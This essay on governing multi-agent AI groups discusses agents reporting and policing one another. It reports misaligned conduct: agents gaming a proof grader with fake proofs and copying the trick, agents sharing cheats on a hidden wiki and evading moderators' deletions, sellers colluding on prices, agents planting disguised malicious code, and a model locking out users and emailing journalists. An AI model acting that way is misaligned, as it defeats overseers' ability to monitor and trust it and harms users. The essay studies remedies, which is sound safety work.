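Nolan mentions no agent that objected or contacted the wiki's moderators. When the moderators began to delete the agents' pages, one agent directed the others to a backup page. But the outside researchers who discovered the wiki were reading what agents had posted there, so they would have had no evidence of an agent that disapproved and left without posting.

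### Can agents tell who is guilty?

Reports are useful only if they are usually right. The 24 agents that objected in DeepMind's run were right about the cheating, but agents in a game at the AI Village convicted an innocent agent.

In AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, twelve agents built a computer game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game unnoticed. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next day.

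Six models drew attention as saboteurs. The other agents caught Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got an egg past them on a second attempt. Some saboteurs were easy to catch. Haiku, for example, announced its plan in the group chat. Opus 4.6 was harder to catch because it hid an egg in a visual shape, which the agents' word filters couldn't detect.

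GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but technical problems had made it quiet, which looked suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was guilty and claimed to find the word "egg" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of its scripts. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised.

The Village's account includes other false accusations but doesn't count all the right and wrong ones, so we can't calculate an error rate from it. If the die had six sides, about two of the 12 agents would have been saboteurs on an average day, and a random accusation would have been right about one time in six. The agents probably did better than that, given how many saboteurs they caught. But unlike DeepMind's agents, they had been warned that saboteurs were likely. That warning and their incentive to look for saboteurs would encourage false alarms as well as good detection.

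The unanimous vote is more worrying than DeepSeek's original mistake. If all eleven agents had checked the script properly, they would have been unlikely to make the same error, so most of them seem to have trusted DeepSeek or followed the group. A large number of complaints may therefore be based on only one agent's evidence. In DeepMind's run, prover-rho avoided this problem by testing the flaw for itself before it complained.

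### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic gives its Claude models different instructions for peers, supervisors and outsiders. In its constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, Anthropic tells Claude not to collude with other AIs in unsafe behaviour, even copies of itself. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic also asks Claude to report dangerous behaviour by any AI to the people Claude works for, even if they haven't asked.

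In the same document, Anthropic tells Claude to all but rule out reporting even serious human misconduct to outsiders without permission, at least for now. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

Anthropic had already seen a model report wrongdoing to outsiders in tests. Its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes scenarios in which users were doing something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged the model to take initiative. The model frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. If a model misreads the evidence, as DeepSeek did in the Village, such steps could harm innocent people before anyone checks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists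 "coaching whistleblowers" among the misbehaviour observed in leading models, alongside sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

The case for restraint depends on the people who receive an internal report acting on it and telling the public when they should. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst ones within two days, but no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident.

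Anthropic's rules can't fully explain how Claude behaved in Song's study. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it will try to preserve the weights of retired models, and Kahn suggests that this might make deletion seem like something to prevent. But the constitution contains no instruction to protect other models, and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 before publishing this version of it.

### Which differences have researchers tested?

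The cases differ in several ways at once, and researchers have tested only some of the differences.

| Condition | DeepMind's run | Hugging Face incident | Song's study | Tested in these cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels between agents | Open and official | Hidden and forbidden | A record of past work | No |
| Relationship | Rivals for credit | Partners in a shared project | Good, mixed or bad colleagues | Yes, by Song's team and the replication |
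| Likely cost to the reported agent | Credit for a fake proof | The end of its run | Shutdown | In part: the replication replaced the AI with a person |
| Way to reach humans | A feedback channel | No obvious one | The task itself was a report | No |
| Reporting agent's own conduct | Usually honest | Usually cheating already | No earlier misconduct | No |

The best-tested difference is the relationship between the agents. Models protected cooperative colleagues more than uncooperative ones, which fits the contrast between DeepMind's agents, which were rivals, and OpenAI's, which were partners. A new way to cheat could help everyone on OpenAI's board, and some agents ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others. But the models in Song's study also protected colleagues they had worked with badly, so rivalry alone may not be enough to make an agent report another.

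The replication changed who would suffer from an honest report by using a human employee, but it didn't change how much they would suffer. So it can't show whether DeepMind's agents would have complained less if the organisers had threatened to shut down the cheating agents.

The agents' own conduct could matter just as much. OpenAI's agents usually found the message board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so reporting the others would have exposed their own misconduct. DeepMind's agents could come across the fake proofs while doing honest work in a library they were allowed to use. A fair comparison would need honest agents to find a hidden board by accident.

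The models differed as well. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In Vaid's coding experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat, while OpenAI's models usually copied the cheat.

DeepMind could test two of the conditions by repeating its run. In one version, it would give credit for every valid proof, so that cheating no longer took anything from honest agents. In another, it would remove the feedback channel and count how many agents looked for another way to reach a human.

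## What would make such reports effective?

The whistleblowers' reports would probably have worked if a well-supported objection could have frozen a suspicious proof within minutes, before many other agents copied it. Nobody has yet tested such a procedure on AI agents. Alternatively, a better autograder would have made the reports unnecessary in this case.

### Repairing the grader

A tool like comparator, which checks each theorem against a trusted copy of the intended statement, would have kept every sham proof out of the library, even if all 100 agents had tried the trick.

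Paglieri's team are more worried about the next flaw. According to The Next Web, they see the contest between cheats and graders as "asymmetric", because the people who maintain a grader must close every gap, while the agents need to find only one, and a large group searches quickly. Suppose each agent had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a new flaw in any hour. A single agent would typically take weeks to find one, but a group of 100 would have a 91% chance of finding at least one within a day. A shared library could then spread it to the rest in minutes, probably faster than a person could write and test a fix.

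How long agents keep finding new tricks after each fix depends on the kind of check. A list of forbidden keywords stops only the tricks someone anticipated, so each new trick needs a new entry. Comparing the theorem with the intended statement rules out a whole class of tricks, including some that nobody has invented yet. Agents could still exploit any bugs in the comparison tool or errors in the trusted statement, but this check leaves them much less to exploit than a keyword list does.

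A group that governs itself still needs someone to decide whether a disputed proof is a fake. If there is a reliable way to decide, the organisers might reserve it for disputes rather than build it into the grader, mainly because of cost. Few organisers could pay an expert to spend an hour on every submission, but they might be able to pay for the few that agents dispute. Objectors can also notice a trick that no existing check covers, as prover-rho did, and supply the evidence needed to repair the grader.

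### The library as a commons

The researchers take their alternative from Ostrom's work on the commons, a term for any resource that a group shares. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains by adding another animal while all of them share the damage. He saw only two remedies, private ownership and government control. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, object that Hardin described a pasture without rules and assumed its users hardly communicated. In laboratory experiments, people overused a shared resource when they decided anonymously and couldn't talk to one another, but not when they could talk face to face.

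Hess and Ostrom extend the idea to knowledge. Reading a proof doesn't use it up the way catching a fish does, so a library rarely suffers from overuse. It can suffer from pollution, and the fakes polluted DeepMind's library. The agents also shared the unsolved problems, which the cheats used up, because once an agent had locked a problem, no other agent could have it.

Ostrom wanted to know why some communities manage a shared forest, fishery or irrigation system for centuries while others fail. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalls spending weeks looking for specific rules that the successful communities had in common, without finding any. She eventually identified eight broader principles. DeepMind's run met few of them:

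| Ostrom's principle | DeepMind's run |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Present: 100 known agents and one library |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | Absent: a fake earned as much credit as a real proof |
| Users help to make the rules | Absent: the organisers set them all |
| Users, or monitors who answer to them, check behaviour | Partial: any agent could read the files, but none had the job of checking them |
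| Penalties that start small and grow | Absent: the instructions threatened only zero credit for the fake |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Absent |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Partial: nobody stopped the boycott, but the agents' demands had no force |
| Large systems have several layers of organisation | Absent: all 100 agents formed one group |

The principles have held up fairly well for natural resources. Michael Cox reviewed 33 later studies for Ostrom and found that 24 supported them moderately or strongly, while one strongly opposed them. Their fit to a library of proofs is less certain. Hess and Ostrom say the principles come from small, homogeneous systems, and they leave the question of whether they fit knowledge commons to further research. Ostrom also warned planners against treating the principles as a blueprint.

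### How agents could dispute a proof

Paglieri's team cite three of the eight principles: graduated sanctions, conflict resolution and collective choice over rules. The published accounts don't describe detailed procedures, so the design below is only one way to apply these principles.

Any agent could dispute another agent's proof, but it would have to attach evidence that others can rerun, such as the test file that prover-rho built.

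A separate arbiter agent that earns no credit for proofs could settle simple disputes and pass difficult ones to a person. Users of the Jyalachitti Forest in Nepal have a similar system, according to Ostrom's chapter. A committee settles small quarrels over firewood and timber, an assembly of users hears harder cases, and users can go to court if necessary. The Dhulikhel Forest, in the same ecological zone, had no cheap local way to settle disputes. Its condition was worsening while Jyalachitti's trees grew back, though the two forests also differed in other ways, including who made the rules.

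Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the test in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in open-source software and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent acted as arbiter and decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. One such group found 266 flaws, so the arrangement can support a lot of work. But Anthropic wasn't testing whether agents could deceive the arbiter.

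While a dispute was open, the platform would hide the file, suspend its author's credit and reopen the problem. Hiding the file matters because many of the agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats that a grader had rejected. If the arbiter cleared the proof, the author would recover the credit with the original submission time, so a false accusation would do little harm to an honest agent.

### What a proven cheat should cost

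After a first offence, an agent might lose its credit for the fake and receive a public notice. After a second, the arbiter would have to approve each of the agent's submissions, and after a third the agent could no longer submit.

Economists who study crime usually argue that the expected punishment must outweigh the gain from breaking a rule. Ostrom, who had studied the police for 15 years, was puzzled that the first penalty in many lasting communities was far too small for that. She concluded that a small first penalty works mainly as information. The offender learns that others are watching, and everyone else learns that the rule is in force. This matters because many people will make the sacrifices a rule requires only while they believe that most others obey it too.

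She saw an example in a Nepali village where farmers shared an irrigation system. If a farmer ignored a verbal warning and three adult members agreed that he had broken the rules, they could put one of his cows in a pen in the middle of the village. The village council gave away the cow's milk until he paid a modest fee. The fee mattered much less than the fact that all his neighbours knew whose cow it was.

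A simple calculation also supports catching more cheats over punishing them harshly. Let p be the chance of earning a problem's credit honestly and q the chance that the system catches a fake. If a caught cheat also loses the credit for s other problems, cheating earns more than honest work on average only when 1 − q − qs is greater than p. With p and q both at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed the credit for 18 problems to remove the advantage of cheating. If q rises to 50%, a penalty of less than one problem's credit is enough.

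Evidence is mixed on whether AI agents respond to penalties as villagers do. Prover-mu started cheating because it saw no sign that anyone enforced the rule, so a visible penalty might have stopped it. But most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even after reading that its author had been penalised, and Okamoto and colleagues found that mentioning a small, unlikely fine made one model far less obedient. Agents may decide that cheating is worth a mild penalty. They also have less to fear from disgrace than farmers do, because they usually have, in Anthropic's words, "no colleague who remembers them".

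### Letting agents change the rules

Collective choice would have let the agents act on their own proposals. They could have voted to adopt the stricter check that several of them had described, or to drop the rule that locked a problem after the first accepted submission.

Agents can also use this power badly. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. In several runs, agents using its Mythos 5 model agreed to hold a speed contest between the languages. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The contest settled the dispute peacefully, but the losers gave up the tasks their users had set them. Organisers could reduce this risk by letting agents tighten the rules themselves but requiring a person's approval to relax them.

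### How fast would a response have to be?

Fakes appeared in the DeepMind run every 48 seconds on average. At that pace, a ten-minute delay lets about 12 more through, and a person who reads complaints once an hour would probably see them only after fakes had got through on all 34 problems.

An automatic quarantine could be much faster. Suppose the platform hides a proof as soon as three agents have independently objected to it, and that this takes three minutes. About four fakes would then be visible at any moment, compared with 34 by the end of the real run. Hiding all 34 would take 102 objections, or about four from each of the 24 whistleblowers.

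Four visible fakes may still be too many, since a single accepted cheat was enough to influence most of Vaid's agents. It would be safer to keep every new proof out of the library until three agents had checked it. Warnings would then come before a cheat was accepted, which is when Vaid found they worked much better.

The delay would be tolerable because Lean has already checked the proof, so the agents only need to confirm that the theorem means what it should. If each check took five minutes, three checks on each of the 37 genuine proofs would have taken about nine hours of agent time, a tenth of what the group spent in its honest first phase.

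Some agent still has to check the proofs, which leaves it less time to earn credit. Ostrom describes the same difficulty in villages, where everyone benefits from monitoring whether or not they help. Some communities pay monitors from a common fund, and others take turns. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers watch their neighbours' fields while waiting for their own turn to draw water, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort. DeepMind could get a similar result by requiring each agent to check three other submissions whenever it makes one.

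### False accusations, floods and rigged votes

Any system that gives weight to accusations will sometimes punish the innocent, as the agents in the AI Village's sabotage game did. Requiring three objections doesn't help much if anyone can object. Suppose each agent wrongly objects to a genuine proof 5% of the time. If all 100 agents read the proof, at least three will object in 88% of cases. If the platform instead picks three agents at random and requires all of them to object, they will wrongly do so in only one case in 8,000.

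This figure holds only if the three checkers make their mistakes independently, and copies of one model may not. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 gave their first piece of work the same name. If three copies misread a proof in the same way, their objections are worth no more than one, and honest work could be at risk as often as once in 20 cases. It would help to use different models as checkers and to keep each checker from seeing the others' verdicts.

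Some accusations would be deliberate lies. An agent could dispute a rival's genuine proof to reopen the problem and claim it. In Anthropic's software conflict, some agents disguised malicious code as another agent's work, so an accuser might also plant evidence. Barring agents from earning credit on any problem they had disputed would be a sensible precaution.

Cheats could also vote to protect one another. Suppose a randomly chosen jury of three decided each dispute by majority, and all 14 cheats in DeepMind's study voted for the fakes. They would hold a majority on about 5% of juries drawn from the whole group, and on 30% of juries drawn only from the 38 agents not classed as unaware. A jury is therefore least reliable when cheating is widespread. Agents also collude readily when they benefit. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel, and by the third round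 they had agreed on minimum prices.

Group size may affect outcomes in ways that are hard to predict. Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London, describes a study in which groups of agents built from the same model reached opposite outcomes on the same task only because one group was larger. A voting rule that works for ten agents would need to be tested again before 100 agents relied on it.

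A majority can also ignore a lone agent that is right. Anthropic gave each agent in groups of four some private facts that pointed to the correct choice, while the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If one agent can show with a repeatable test that a proof is fake, the arbiter should act without waiting for others to agree.

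Finally, agents can overwhelm a system with requests. When Anthropic had agents compete for limited computing capacity, one run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents could also file too many complaints. Requiring a deposit of credit for each complaint would discourage this, but it would exclude agents that hadn't yet solved anything, and at least 63 of the 100 agents were in that position at 12:15. A limit of one or two open complaints per agent would be fairer.

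### Open channels

All these procedures require agents to see one another's work, which is also how the cheating spread. Clark argues that openness is still worth the risk. Agents seem determined to communicate and will improvise hidden channels if they have no official ones, as OpenAI's agents did. If their messages pass through a shared system, people can watch for deception and perhaps intervene. Paglieri's team likewise recommend "explicit, transparent, and auditable" channels that both people and agents can inspect.

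This is a good argument for recording what agents tell each other, but DeepMind's run shows that a record alone doesn't stop anything, because someone has to read it in time. Axios reports 70,000 messages from OpenAI's hidden board. A person reading one every ten seconds would need more than 190 hours to read them all, so other AI models would have to do most of the reading.

Agents also might not discuss everything in an official channel. When Anthropic removed all direct communication from its pricing game, the sellers still colluded by matching one another's public prices to the penny, so an observer who read only their messages would have found nothing.

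Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, explain why a remedy for one problem can worsen another. They distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Better communication should reduce the first two, but it can make collusion easier. They also identify seven risk factors, most of which fit DeepMind's run:

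| Risk factor | Example in DeepMind's run |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: some agents know what others don't | 62 agents never learned of the flaw |
| Network effects: a small change alters the whole group | One agent's discovery spread through the library |
| Selection pressures: training or competition favours bad behaviour | Competition for credit led hesitant agents to cheat |
| Destabilising dynamics: agents' reactions feed on one another | Each accepted fake encouraged more copies |
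| Commitment and trust: agents lack credible promises or threats | The threatened penalty looked like a bluff |
| Emergent agency: a group has goals or abilities its members lack | No clear example |
| Multi-agent security: groups create new openings for attack | Files that agents trusted carried the exploit |

Hammond and colleagues don't count a risk as multi-agent if it would arise in much the same way with a single AI system. By that standard, prover-theta found an ordinary flaw in a grader, and the natural remedy is a better grader. The spread of the trick was a group problem, and for failures of trust they recommend research on institutions as well as monitoring. They also list collusion as a threat to safety schemes in which AI systems check one another, which would include any scheme that relies on agents to report their peers.

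### Which remedies have researchers tested?

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Compare each theorem with a trusted statement | Tools exist, and the maintainers of Formal Conjectures use them |
| Have an AI reviewer check submissions | Tested by Vaid and by Hu's team: catches most cheats, but agents may copy rejected ones they can still read |
| Let agents warn their peers | Tested by Vaid: works well before a cheat is accepted and much less well afterwards |
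| Announce that a cheat was penalised | Tested by Vaid: reduces copying, but most agents still copy |
| Combine peer review with an arbiter | Used by Anthropic to find security flaws, not to stop cheating |
| Quarantine disputed proofs | Only proposed |
| Graduated sanctions | Studied in human communities, only proposed for AI agents |
| Let agents vote on rules | Studied in human communities, only proposed for AI agents |

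Anyone running a group like DeepMind's today could start by comparing statements and keeping unchecked proofs out of the library. Neither measure gives agents power over one another, so agents can't use them to take revenge. Sanctions and votes do give agents that power, so organisers should first try them on work where a wrongly convicted agent would lose, at most, credit for a proof.
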